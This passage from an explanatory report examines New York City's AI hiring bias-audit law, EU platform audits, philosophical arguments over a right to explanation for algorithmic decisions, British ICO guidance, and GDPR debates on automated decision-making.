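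- women's selection rate: 40 / 100 = 0.40
- women's impact ratio: 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80

The warning line in the Barcelona audit comes from the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb under which American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so this tool just passes. The rule is not the legal test for discrimination, and it doesn't account for sample size. A ratio of 0.85 with 10,000 applicants of each sex would almost certainly reflect a real difference but would still pass.

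Applicants who don't state their sex or race cause a bigger problem, because the published ratio can be the same whether there is a large disparity or none. Suppose another 50 people apply without recording their sex, and the tool advances 10 of them. The auditor must report their number but leaves them out of the calculation, so the published ratio stays at 0.80. If all 50 were women, then 50 of 150 women advanced, a rate of 0.33, and the women's ratio would be 0.67. If all 50 were men, both sexes advanced at a rate of 0.40 and the ratio would be 1. If the 10 who advanced were men and the other 40 were women, the women's ratio would be 0.52.

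Many tools give applicants a score instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, even though few employers use the median as their cut-off. If 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above it, the audit reports a high ratio of 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, 14 men and six women, the ratio of their interview rates is 0.43, which the audit would not have to mention.

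The law also doesn't set a pass mark. In the department's own example of a proper audit, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could post that result and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144, although it might well be breaching other discrimination law.

### Few employers posted an audit

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audits, as a job seeker would. They did this in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, and found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

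The study can't show how many of the 95% of employers for which students found no audit were breaking the law. Such an employer may not use this kind of software at all, or may give it too little weight to come under the law. It may have posted an audit that a student couldn't find in half an hour, or it may have an audit and be hiding it. An outsider can't distinguish these cases because the employer decides whether the law applies and doesn't have to tell anyone. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*. They stress that the term describes what the public can know, not a third state between obeying the law and breaking it.

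They also emailed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One employer posted a bias audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool did not fall under the law.

The sample consisted mostly of employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. The students also didn't submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. Neither limit affects the argument about null compliance, which follows from the wording of the law.

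There is some evidence that employers hid unfavourable results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

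An employer could have a sound financial reason to do this. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. (It might be higher for an employer with many applicants, because the law counts each missing notice as a separate violation.) If an employer saw a 1% chance of paying the full $547,500, its expected cost would be about $5,500. But publishing a ratio of 0.7 would give evidence to any rejected applicant who wanted to sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost far more.

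### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. This took hundreds of hours, because the city keeps no central list and some employers overwrote last year's audit with the new one at the same web address. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies used applicant tracking software, much of which involves some automation.

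In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. A single audit can contain dozens of ratios, and one low ratio is enough to include it in the 53%. That, along with the larger size of the later collection, may help explain why the figure looks so different from the Cornell result. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparing men with women overall.

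Missing information was a more serious problem than low ratios. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several this was true of most applicants. Auditors don't have to report how these applicants fared, so Gerchick and colleagues calculated lower bounds for the ratios by assuming that all of them belonged to one group and none advanced. In the example above, that would make the women's rate 40 / 150, or 0.27, and their ratio 0.53. On this assumption, 70% of the ratios the researchers could test might be below 0.8.

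The researchers say this worst case is unlikely in practice. When they assumed instead that the unrecorded applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the share that might be below 0.8 fell to 28%. The estimate from the published figures therefore depends heavily on the assumption, ranging from 28% to 70%. Employers could narrow this range with little effort by reporting how many of the unrecorded applicants advanced, which they presumably know.

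In 16% of the reports, the audit used invented data, so it didn't measure how the tool treats people. The law allows this when an employer has too little real data for a statistically significant result. In one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. In another, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

Even when an audit uses data on real applicants, those people may have applied to other employers. Employers that use the same tool can pool their data, and readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit. For example, JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools made by the vendor HireVue, and these audits seemed to include results from the same analyses. An applicant rejected by one of these companies could learn little from its audit about how that company had used the tool.

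The audits also contained errors. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1, because it always compares a group with the most-selected group, yet 54% of the audits reported at least one that did, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups counted for the comparison. The law requires a new audit every year for a tool still in use, but the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

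### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

A regulator could have caught many of these faults. The State Comptroller examined how the city's department enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, and published the results in December 2025.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling the city's 311 hotline. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of these calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

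The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because some companies may account for more than one potential violation. The department also declined to investigate all 17 fully, so nobody knows how many were actual violations. The gap still reflects badly on the department. It is hard to put much trust in its lower figure, because the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

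All 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled, and all had published something. The review therefore could not have found an employer that used a hiring tool and posted nothing, which is a more serious breach and probably a more common one.

It is unclear how free the department was to look for such employers. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. The department said that it lacked resources and that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, but refused to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint or to research why complaints were so rare. Timko and Schmidt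 report all this fairly, though their employer, DCI Consulting Group, performs these bias audits and carried out a fifth of those in the Gerchick collection.

### Enforcement in 2026

The department has since become much more aggressive, but not obviously about hiring software. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. His first initiatives, in January 2026, targeted hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) listed algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities, along with more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advised clients to inventory their automated hiring tools. In a speech that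 autumn, Levine promised to enforce existing laws against AI companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

No fine for a missing or defective bias audit seems to have become public so far. DCWP can win large penalties in the job market, though. It announced, for example, that an employment agency had been ordered to pay more than $2.2 million in civil penalties in a case over illegal fees. An illegal fee is easier to prove, since the job seeker knows about it and may have a receipt. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

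### Audits of very large platforms in the EU

The European Union's Digital Services Act differs on nearly every point. It requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The audits cover all of a platform's main duties under the Act, including assessing and reducing risks to children or elections, so they are much broader than a calculation of impact ratios.

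| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the duty applies | The employer | The European Commission, by naming the platform |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | Employer or vendor | The platform |
| Auditor's access | Not specified | All relevant data and premises |
| Verdict | None required | Positive, positive with comments, or negative |
| After a poor result | Nothing | The platform must act on the recommendations or justify not doing so |
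| Who receives the report | Nobody; the employer posts a summary | The Commission and a national regulator, then the public |
| Maximum fine | $1,500 per violation | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

Since the Commission publishes the names of the platforms, anyone can see whether an audit is missing, so null compliance can't arise. Large accountancy and consulting firms did most of the first-round audits, which the platforms published in late 2024. EY audited Meta and Google, for example, and KPMG audited TikTok. The auditors generally found that platforms met most of their duties but reached negative conclusions on some, which shows that paying the auditor doesn't guarantee a clean report.

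The auditors had less guidance where the Act is vague. It requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against serious risks but doesn't specify how much they must reduce those risks. Checking that a complaints form exists is far easier than judging whether a recommendation system is safe enough for teenagers.

It is also hard to credit the audits with the Commission's enforcement. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and announced preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audits were public. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising archive and obstacles for researchers. The Commission has its own powers to demand information and would probably have reached the same result without an auditor. The audits may still have prompted platforms to fix smaller faults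 before anyone investigated them, but there is little public record of such fixes.

### False assurance or a first step?

Critics argue that a weak audit is worse than none, because it makes a tool look trustworthy when nobody has properly tested it. Local Law 144 does not require companies to prove that their hiring software is not racist or sexist, although news reports said it did when the law took effect. One vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group. Gerchick and colleagues also found that one auditor declared tools had "passed" when the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants was unknown. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

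These claims are misleading, but it is less certain that they mislead many people. The Cornell students could rarely find the audits even when looking for them, so an ordinary applicant is unlikely to have been reassured by one. The greater danger may be inside companies, where a manager who sees a dashboard showing no problems has a reason to stop asking questions, though none of the studies measured this.

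Defenders reply that a weak mandate can be a start. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list many faults in the law but welcome it as a precedent that will help to standardise independent audits. Their firm, Eticas, sells software for complying with the law, so they are likely to view it favourably, but their argument has some merit. At least 11 firms have now performed these audits, and researchers have built an open dataset of the results. Without the mandate, there would have been almost nothing to check. Because of it, employers posted audits, researchers collected them, and the Comptroller used the researchers' lists to show that the department had missed likely violations.

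The law also changed what some employers do. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found employers avoiding the tools altogether even though nobody was enforcing the law, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using them for jobs in New York. We don't know whether applicants benefited. The human recruiters who took over may be more or less biased than the software, and they don't have to publish an impact ratio.

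The claim that weak rules lead to stricter ones has less support. State legislators proposed bills in 2024 to close the loopholes in New York City's law (Fisher Phillips, *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, 2024), but the law still has the same gaps. Illinois has since gone further in one respect. Since January 2026, it has required notice of AI in employment decisions and prohibited using AI to discriminate (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). This addresses the missing pass mark, but it is unclear whether New York's experience influenced Illinois.

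On balance, the law's defenders seem right that it was better than nothing, mainly because outsiders did so much unpaid work with what it produced, but that is not a reason to copy it.

### Which design features mattered

The law's most damaging fault was that it let employers decide whether it applied to them, because its other faults affect only the audits that exist. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. The two employers with the same CV software would then both need an audit. Some employers would have to pay for audits of tools that hardly influence their decisions, but that seems acceptable.

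A public register would help almost as much. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to file an audit with the regulator before using a tool, including a version number and the dates of the data. The department could then find missing or outdated audits by searching a list, without waiting for a complaint that may never reach it through the hotline.

Better rules on data would make the audits more informative. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want audits to use only real data from the past 12 months and from hiring relevant to New York. They would also abolish the rule that lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. They are right that this rule hides the groups most exposed to unfair treatment, such as Native Americans. But a ratio based on eight people can change a lot when one more of them gets an interview, so auditors should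 publish these figures and clearly state their uncertainty, or combine data from several years.

A pass mark is the most obvious addition, but on its own it could backfire. Employers already have a reason to hide a ratio of 0.7, and they would have a stronger one if that ratio made the tool illegal. The present law would let them hide it by deciding that the tool falls outside the law's scope. A promise not to use published audits in lawsuits would weaken the incentive to hide bad results, but it would take evidence away from people the tool had wrongly rejected. Raising the chance of getting caught seems better. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators fully re-examine a small random share of audited systems, running the software themselves to check that the data came from the tool in use. That would take staff and technical skill, which the department lacked for the law's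 first two years and says it is now acquiring.

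## What explanation is a person owed, and why?

Even a perfect bias audit would show a refused loan applicant only how the bank treats people like her. She will probably want the bank to explain its decision about her. Philosophers disagree about whether the bank owes her that explanation, and what it would have to contain depends partly on what she needs it for.

### Four purposes

An explanation can help the applicant understand the refusal, contest it, or get a better result next time. The bank may also owe her reasons because it has made a serious decision about her, even if she cannot use them.

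Suppose a bank's model counts €9,400 of another woman's debts as a loan applicant's own, and the bank tells the applicant only that her debts were too high. This is a true account of what lowered her score, and if she has a small car loan, she may well accept it. She can't discover the error unless the bank tells her the figure and where it came from. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) uses a very similar example, a woman whose lender cites her short credit history and high debts, to argue that scholars have confused explaining a decision with enabling someone to challenge it.

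Advice for next time could do harm here. If the bank tells her that she would have qualified with €4,000 less debt, she might spend a year paying off a car loan that was never the problem. And if she wants the bank to treat her as someone who is owed reasons, it must also explain why unpaid debts are a fair ground for refusing anyone.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, explain why one explanation rarely serves all these purposes. They distinguish justification (whether an organisation should use a model at all) from *recourse* (changing a future decision) and *contestability* (having information that supports a demand to revoke a past decision). Experts can justify a model by its overall track record, which most applicants could not check themselves, whereas recourse and contestability concern one person's case.

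Advice on recourse assumes that the decision was sound and that the bank wants to help. Someone contesting a decision suspects that it was unsound, and the bank may prefer that she doesn't find the error. She also needs different facts. In Huang and Grote's example, a rejected job applicant called Kenji would have been hired if he'd had one more year of experience, or if he were white. The first fact helps him plan, while the second gives him grounds for a complaint. An employer could hide the discrimination by truthfully disclosing only the first.

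Kenji should get a review if he can show a serious possibility of error, without first having to prove his case. But ruling out discrimination takes many statements about whether different characteristics would have changed the decision, because a model might reject someone for a combination of characteristics even when changing either one alone would make no difference. For two characteristics, such as race and sex, there are three changes to check (race, sex, or both). For ten, with one alternative value each, there are 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, which is too many to list in a rejection letter.

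### Vredenburgh's argument for a right

The best-known philosophical argument for a right to explanation is by Kate Vredenburgh. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases it on *informed self-advocacy*, a person's ability to represent her interests to decision-makers and to find her way through their rules. The argument runs as follows:

1. People have a right to some protection if it guards a weighty and widespread interest against a real threat, guards it better than the alternatives, and has a tolerable cost.
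2. Informed self-advocacy is such an interest in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid. They need it to influence the rules, to plan around them, and to correct mistakes.
3. Opaque algorithms and opaque bureaucracies both threaten this interest.
4. Explanations protect it better than evidence alone does.
5. Decision-makers can provide suitable explanations at a tolerable cost.

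The fourth premise needs the most defence, because people sometimes have enough evidence to challenge a decision without an explanation. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill service jobs in the United States in 2012 and 2013. All the applications included personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination against people with bipolar disorder. His father filed a complaint without ever receiving an explanation. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a father who is a lawyer. They wouldn't know what the test was supposed to measure or why using it might be wrong, so they also need the employer's reasons for relying on it.

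Vredenburgh concedes that detailed personal explanations for everyone would be too expensive, and that many people couldn't use them. The right therefore requires only that decision-makers describe the relevant rules in general terms, give the main reasons for them, say what people can usually do to satisfy them, and provide free experts to help. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received notices citing a "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which form or signature was missing.

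Knowing the general rule an algorithm follows can help people correct its mistakes. The Australian government used an algorithm to detect welfare overpayments by spreading a person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, when she claims benefits. The algorithm counts A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, and produces a debt notice. According to Vredenburgh, once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without an explanation of each notice.

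The argument is strongest when the rule itself is faulty, as it is here. It is weaker for the loan applicant, because the bank's rule about debts may be sensible, and knowing it would not reveal the credit file error. Vredenburgh partly allows for this by requiring more personal explanations where credit greatly affects people's lives. A free expert might also find the error, but only by looking at the applicant's data. In practice, the modest right would have to expand to cover her.

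Cordasco and Véliz (2026), in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, argue that self-advocacy can't support a general right to explanation. They say an explanation must be true and independently checkable to serve self-advocacy, but demanding such explanations worsens open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker has to discover the right criteria along the way. Legality, fairness or trust may still require a full explanation in particular cases.

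This is a serious objection for something like choosing a chief executive, where a board may recognise the right person before it can say why. It seems less serious for a bank loan, since the bank knows in advance that it wants borrowers who will repay. An employer or lender could also tell people which data it used without making its decisions less accurate.

### What a decision-maker owes before anyone complains

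Self-advocacy leaves much of the work to the affected person. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2025), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, start from the decision-maker's duties instead. They argue that people who make decisions about others owe them *consideration*, that organisations sometimes violate this duty by using automated systems, and that such violations are a strong reason not to use opaque ones.

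Part of the duty is about evidence. *What we owe to decision-subjects* discusses accuracy, the failure to use available evidence, and evidence that is morally inadmissible. In the loan case, the bank had the applicant's date of birth and could have compared it with the one in the credit file. The bank failed her by not doing so, and it would have failed her even if she had never asked why she was refused. The other part is practical and covers the rules a decision-maker uses to turn evidence into a decision. The bank might owe it to her to consider how a refusal would harm her, as well as what a default would cost the bank.

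This account explains better than Vredenburgh's why a careless decision wrongs someone who can't or won't advocate for herself, such as a person with severe dementia. It also explains why a bank can wrong an applicant by refusing her because of another woman's debts, even if she was a bad risk anyway and the refusal was correct. But it provides less support for a right to be told anything. A bank that considered her application carefully and then sent a one-line refusal might have met most of its duty.

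Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, would require the decision-maker to justify the decision, because they think fairness and contestation depend less on seeing how an algorithm works than on understanding why its decision is correct. Their standard is a good test of the refusal letter. The bank can describe in full how its model turned €9,400 of debt into a score of 584, but it can't show that the refusal was correct, because the debts weren't hers. Still, a bank that trusted the wrong file might write a persuasive justification, so she would also need to see the data.

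### The argument that there is no such right

Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue in "No right to an explanation" (2025) that people have no general right to an explanation. They accept that explanations sometimes serve important moral purposes. But they find a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, a summary by MINT, the research group with which both are affiliated.

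Huang and Grote, among others, object that a right to explanation would require far more transparency from institutions than people now expect from service industries, public policy or even good scientific practice. They argue that imposing this requirement only on algorithms would be a double standard and could distort how institutions are designed. They conclude that the right's supporters must either give it a very different target or abandon it.

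The argument is most convincing against a right that covers every decision. Few people think a music app must justify its playlist, and Vredenburgh also excludes low-stakes decisions. The argument is also convincing where another protection would work better. If the bank had to check every credit file against the applicant's date of birth, most people in her position would get their loans and not need an explanation.

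Huang and Grote reply that rejecting the right leaves individuals without agency, since they would have to trust institutions to find and correct mistakes. The bank in this example didn't find its mistake. In an earlier paper, Vredenburgh partly answers the worry about cost by pointing out that lenders and public bodies in several legal systems already have to give reasons and continue to operate. This shows that institutions can afford to give some explanations, but not that they could afford the detailed ones a person needs to contest a decision.

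Other critics think accuracy matters more than explanation. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, discusses several of them, including Alex John London, who argues that doctors have long used effective treatments without knowing why they work. Insisting on an explainable system when an opaque one is more accurate could leave patients undiagnosed. Maya Krishnan adds that organisations can detect discrimination from the pattern of results, without explaining any single one.

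Buijsman answers these critics on their own terms. In most high-stakes settings a person makes the final decision, and an accurate system doesn't guarantee that the person will decide well. In one experiment, people used an AI system that was right 86% of the time to help them judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They got 53.9% right, slightly worse than the 55.5% scored by people without help, because they kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where they disagreed with the system. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates. Those with an AI that was 85% accurate did worse than those with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort.

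These experiments are good evidence that accuracy isn't enough, but much weaker evidence that explanations would help. Buijsman concedes that current explanations of AI outputs usually fall short. The proposed solution is that the opaque system only assists, and a person can explain the final decision without referring to it. At the bank, a loan officer would decide each case on grounds she could state and defend. If checking a refusal took 20 minutes, 10,000 refusals a year would take about 3,300 hours, or the work of roughly two full-time employees. That seems affordable for a bank of this size, but the solution only works if the officer's stated grounds are her real ones.

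### Are human reasons any better?

People's explanations of their own decisions are often inaccurate. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who found that healthy people asked why they preferred one item to another gave plausible reasons that hadn't driven the choice, though they weren't lying. Similarly, a loan officer who says she refused someone because of his debts may sincerely believe it, even if she was reacting to his accent.

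Zerilli and colleagues built an argument on this kind of evidence in 2019, which Hill reconstructs in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. The first premise is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision-maker. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to ask for more transparency from AI. On this view, we should accept important decisions from machines we can't see into because we already accept them from people whose heads we can't see into.

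Hill accepts the first premise for the sake of argument but disputes the second. Human thinking is opaque, but it is fairly stable and similar from one person to the next, and we have long experience of how it goes wrong. AI systems change quickly, and developers build them from very different data for different goals. When these systems discriminate, both the discrimination and the ways it is hidden may be new. The same opacity can therefore be more dangerous in a machine.

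This seems right for new systems, though perhaps less so for a credit model that a bank has used and tested for years. Scale is a better reason to be strict about the bank's model, because a faulty model may affect all of the bank's applicants, while a prejudiced loan officer affects the people who come to her desk.

Yet the comparison also raises the standard for people. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that when a public agency uses AI to explain its decisions, the explanation should give the actual reasons, not a later justification meant to discourage appeals. It says officials' own explanations have the same problem, and that legal rules requiring true reasons have limited effect because courts can't easily see how an official reasoned. We tolerate this partly because we have no choice. The bank can store a model's inputs and run the same version again without the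 €9,400 of debt, but nobody can rerun a loan officer's decision this way.

The weakness of human explanations is a good reason to rely less on anyone's account of their own reasoning, and to ask both people and machines for things that someone else can check, such as the data, the rule and the reasons recorded at the time. It does little to justify accepting weak explanations from machines. Vredenburgh's right applies to human and machine decisions alike, since a bureaucracy that never tells people its rules harms them whether or not it uses a computer.

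### The British guidance and its six types of explanation

In 2020, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute turned some of these ideas into practical advice for organisations. *Explaining decisions made with AI* is written for compliance teams, technical staff and senior managers. It has four principles: be transparent, be accountable, consider the context, and reflect on the system's impact on the people affected and on society.

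Like Leslie's guide, it separates process from outcome. A *process-based explanation* shows that the organisation designed and ran the system responsibly, while an *outcome-based explanation* gives the reasons for one particular decision in everyday language. If a person was meaningfully involved, it must also cover how and why that person reached a judgement with the AI's help. ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* then describes six types of explanation, most of which can have both kinds of content. The bank could give the applicant all six:

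| Type | What the bank might tell the applicant |
|---|---|
| Rationale | Your score was 584, and we require 620. Unpaid debts lowered it more than anything else. |
| Responsibility | Our lending department answers for this decision, and an outside supplier built the model. You can ask our review team to have a person reconsider it, which takes ten working days. |
| Data | We used the income of €31,000 that you declared, and a credit bureau file showing €9,400 of unpaid debts with two lenders. |
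| Fairness | We check every quarter whether the model treats men and women with similar finances alike. We also compared your result with those of similar applicants and found no difference in treatment. |
| Safety and performance | We regularly test the model's predictions against actual repayments. In the latest test it was right about 88% of borrowers. |
| Impact | Before introducing the model, we assessed how refusals affect people who depend on credit, and we still monitor this. We don't report refusals to other lenders. |

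Only the data explanation is likely to expose the mistake. The rationale explanation is accurate but easy to misread, and the fairness explanation may falsely reassure her, because "similar applicants" means people with €9,400 of unpaid debts. The responsibility explanation shows her where to complain once she has grounds to.

The ICO recognises these differences. It lists challenging a decision as one purpose of the data explanation, and changing one's behaviour as one purpose of the rationale explanation. But it says that an organisation may not need to supply every type, and should choose according to the context and what the affected people need. This is sensible for a shop's recommendation system, but it lets a bank decide which explanations to give when one of them might reveal the bank's own mistake.

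The guidance also describes the primary aim of an explanation as justifying the result to the person affected. That goes further than many companies do, since it means giving reasons and not just describing the software. However, an organisation that tries to justify its result has already assumed that the result is right. A bank considering the applicant's interests would first ask her whether the data were correct.

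The guidance is now somewhat out of date. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025, and the ICO put the guidance under review, warning that it might change. By July 2026 the ICO's page on the six types carried a notice that all the Act's data protection provisions were in force, but the six types had not changed. No revised edition seems to have appeared. An organisation can still use the guidance to plan its explanations, but should check the current law separately.

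### What the bank may withhold

Even a strong right to explanation has limits, because a full explanation can harm other people. The usual grounds for withholding part of an explanation are trade secrets, other people's data and the risk of fraud, and some of these can justify withholding more than others.

Trade secrets justify withholding less information than companies tend to claim. In Washington, D.C., teachers lost their jobs partly because of scores from a complex, proprietary model that nobody could explain to them. A dismissed teacher mostly needs to know which results counted against her, whether they were hers, and why the city thought they measured good teaching. An employer can usually explain this without revealing the formula. Where it can't, Vredenburgh thinks we should reconsider the legal protection for secrecy. Dismissing someone based on a secret formula also seems hard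 to defend, since the city could have assessed its teachers another way.

Other people's data deserve more protection, because those people have done nothing to forfeit it. If the bank names the two lenders behind the €9,400, it reveals another woman's finances to the applicant, though it believes the debts are the applicant's when it writes the letter. The bank can reduce this risk by giving the applicant only the total at first. If she disputes it, the bank can ask the credit bureau to compare dates of birth and addresses. She then learns that the file is not hers without seeing what else is in it.

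Privacy also limits how many questions a person can put to a model. Huang and Grote would let people test their own "what if" statements with a caseworker's help, but each answer may reveal a little about the people in the training data, so they accept a cap that depends on what is at stake. Kenji might use up his questions before he asks the one about race, which is a good reason to provide the caseworker.

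The risk of fraud depends on what the disclosed fact measures. If the bank tells people that paying off debts improves their chances, some will do so and become safer borrowers, which is what the bank wants. Vredenburgh favours explanations of this type for that reason. But if the bank also flags applications sent at night from a newly activated phone, disclosing this would help fraudsters avoid the check without making anyone more honest, so the bank can reasonably keep it from the public. Huang and Grote also worry that well-off people find it easier to adapt to disclosed criteria, so disclosure can widen inequalities. Secrecy doesn't solve this, because well-off people can also pay consultants to guess the criteria. Giving everyone else free advice would be fairer.

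The bank shouldn't have the final say on any of these grounds, because it has an interest in the outcome. It may engage in what Huang and Grote, borrowing a term, call *explanation hacking*, which means giving people only the true explanations that suit the decision-maker. A bank could do this without claiming secrecy, by writing about the applicant's debts and never mentioning the credit bureau.

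The bank still has to make the first decision, since no outside body could read 10,000 refusal letters a year before they went out. But it should tell her that it has left something out, and on what grounds, because otherwise she has no reason to object. If she objects, an independent body should see the full explanation in confidence and decide how much of it she gets. This could be a regulator or a court, as EU law provides for trade secrets. An expert provided free of charge, as Vredenburgh proposes, could help her at that stage and might notice that several other people with common names had received the same letter.

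## Where does the law give a right to an explanation?

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. The European Union adopted broader rules on automated decisions in 2016, and lawyers argued for almost nine years about whether those rules gave anyone a right to an explanation. The EU's top court has now ruled that they do, but only for decisions in which no human played a real part.

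### What the GDPR provides

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, governs how organisations use personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

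Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decision-making, and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing. Under Articles 13 and 14, an organisation must provide this information around the time it obtains their data. People can also request it at any time under Article 15.

The GDPR explicitly mentions a right to an explanation only once, in Recital 71, which is part of the preamble. The recital repeats the safeguards in Article 22 almost word for word but adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create rights by themselves, so the legal force of this right depended on whether the articles already contained it.

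### Three readings of the same text

Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, said that the law would "effectively create" such a right. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions. People could then find out which inputs mattered most, or whether the model was less likely to recommend a loan to someone from a minority. They wrote for machine-learning researchers and said little about exactly where in the law the right came from.

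Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied a year later in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished explanations of how a system works in general from explanations of a specific decision. A lender can tell people before they apply that its model uses income and debts, but it can't tell an applicant that she was refused because of her debts until it has made that decision. They argued that the GDPR required only the general kind of explanation, and they called this requirement a "right to be informed".

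Wachter and colleagues' best evidence was the drafting history. The European Parliament had wanted to put a right to an explanation in Article 22, where it would have been binding. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, suggested putting it in a non-binding recital instead, and the final text did so. Wachter and colleagues concluded that the legislators had deliberately left the right out of Article 22. They added that Articles 13 and 14 apply when an organisation collects data, before there is a decision to explain. They thought Article 15 was equally limited, based on how courts and governments had applied the EU's earlier data protection law.

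Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, answered that meaningful information about the logic of a decision is an explanation, whatever it is called. The information must make sense to the person receiving it, who probably has no technical training. They proposed testing the information by what it enables her to do, such as understanding the decision well enough to tell whether she has a discrimination claim. If a technology can't meet this standard, organisations can't lawfully use it for such decisions.

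Others doubted that the text supported any firm conclusion. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) called it a "strange mishmash" that different member states might interpret differently, and described Article 22 as mainly a right to stop the processing unless a human reviews the decision.

Wachter and colleagues had the better argument about Article 22, because the drafting history is hard to explain any other way. Their argument about Article 15 was weaker. A person can make an access request after a decision as well as before it, so their point about timing doesn't apply. They also acknowledged that a court might count an explanation among the "suitable measures" that Article 22 requires. When the question reached the EU's top court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the court based its answer on Article 15.

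### When a score is itself a decision

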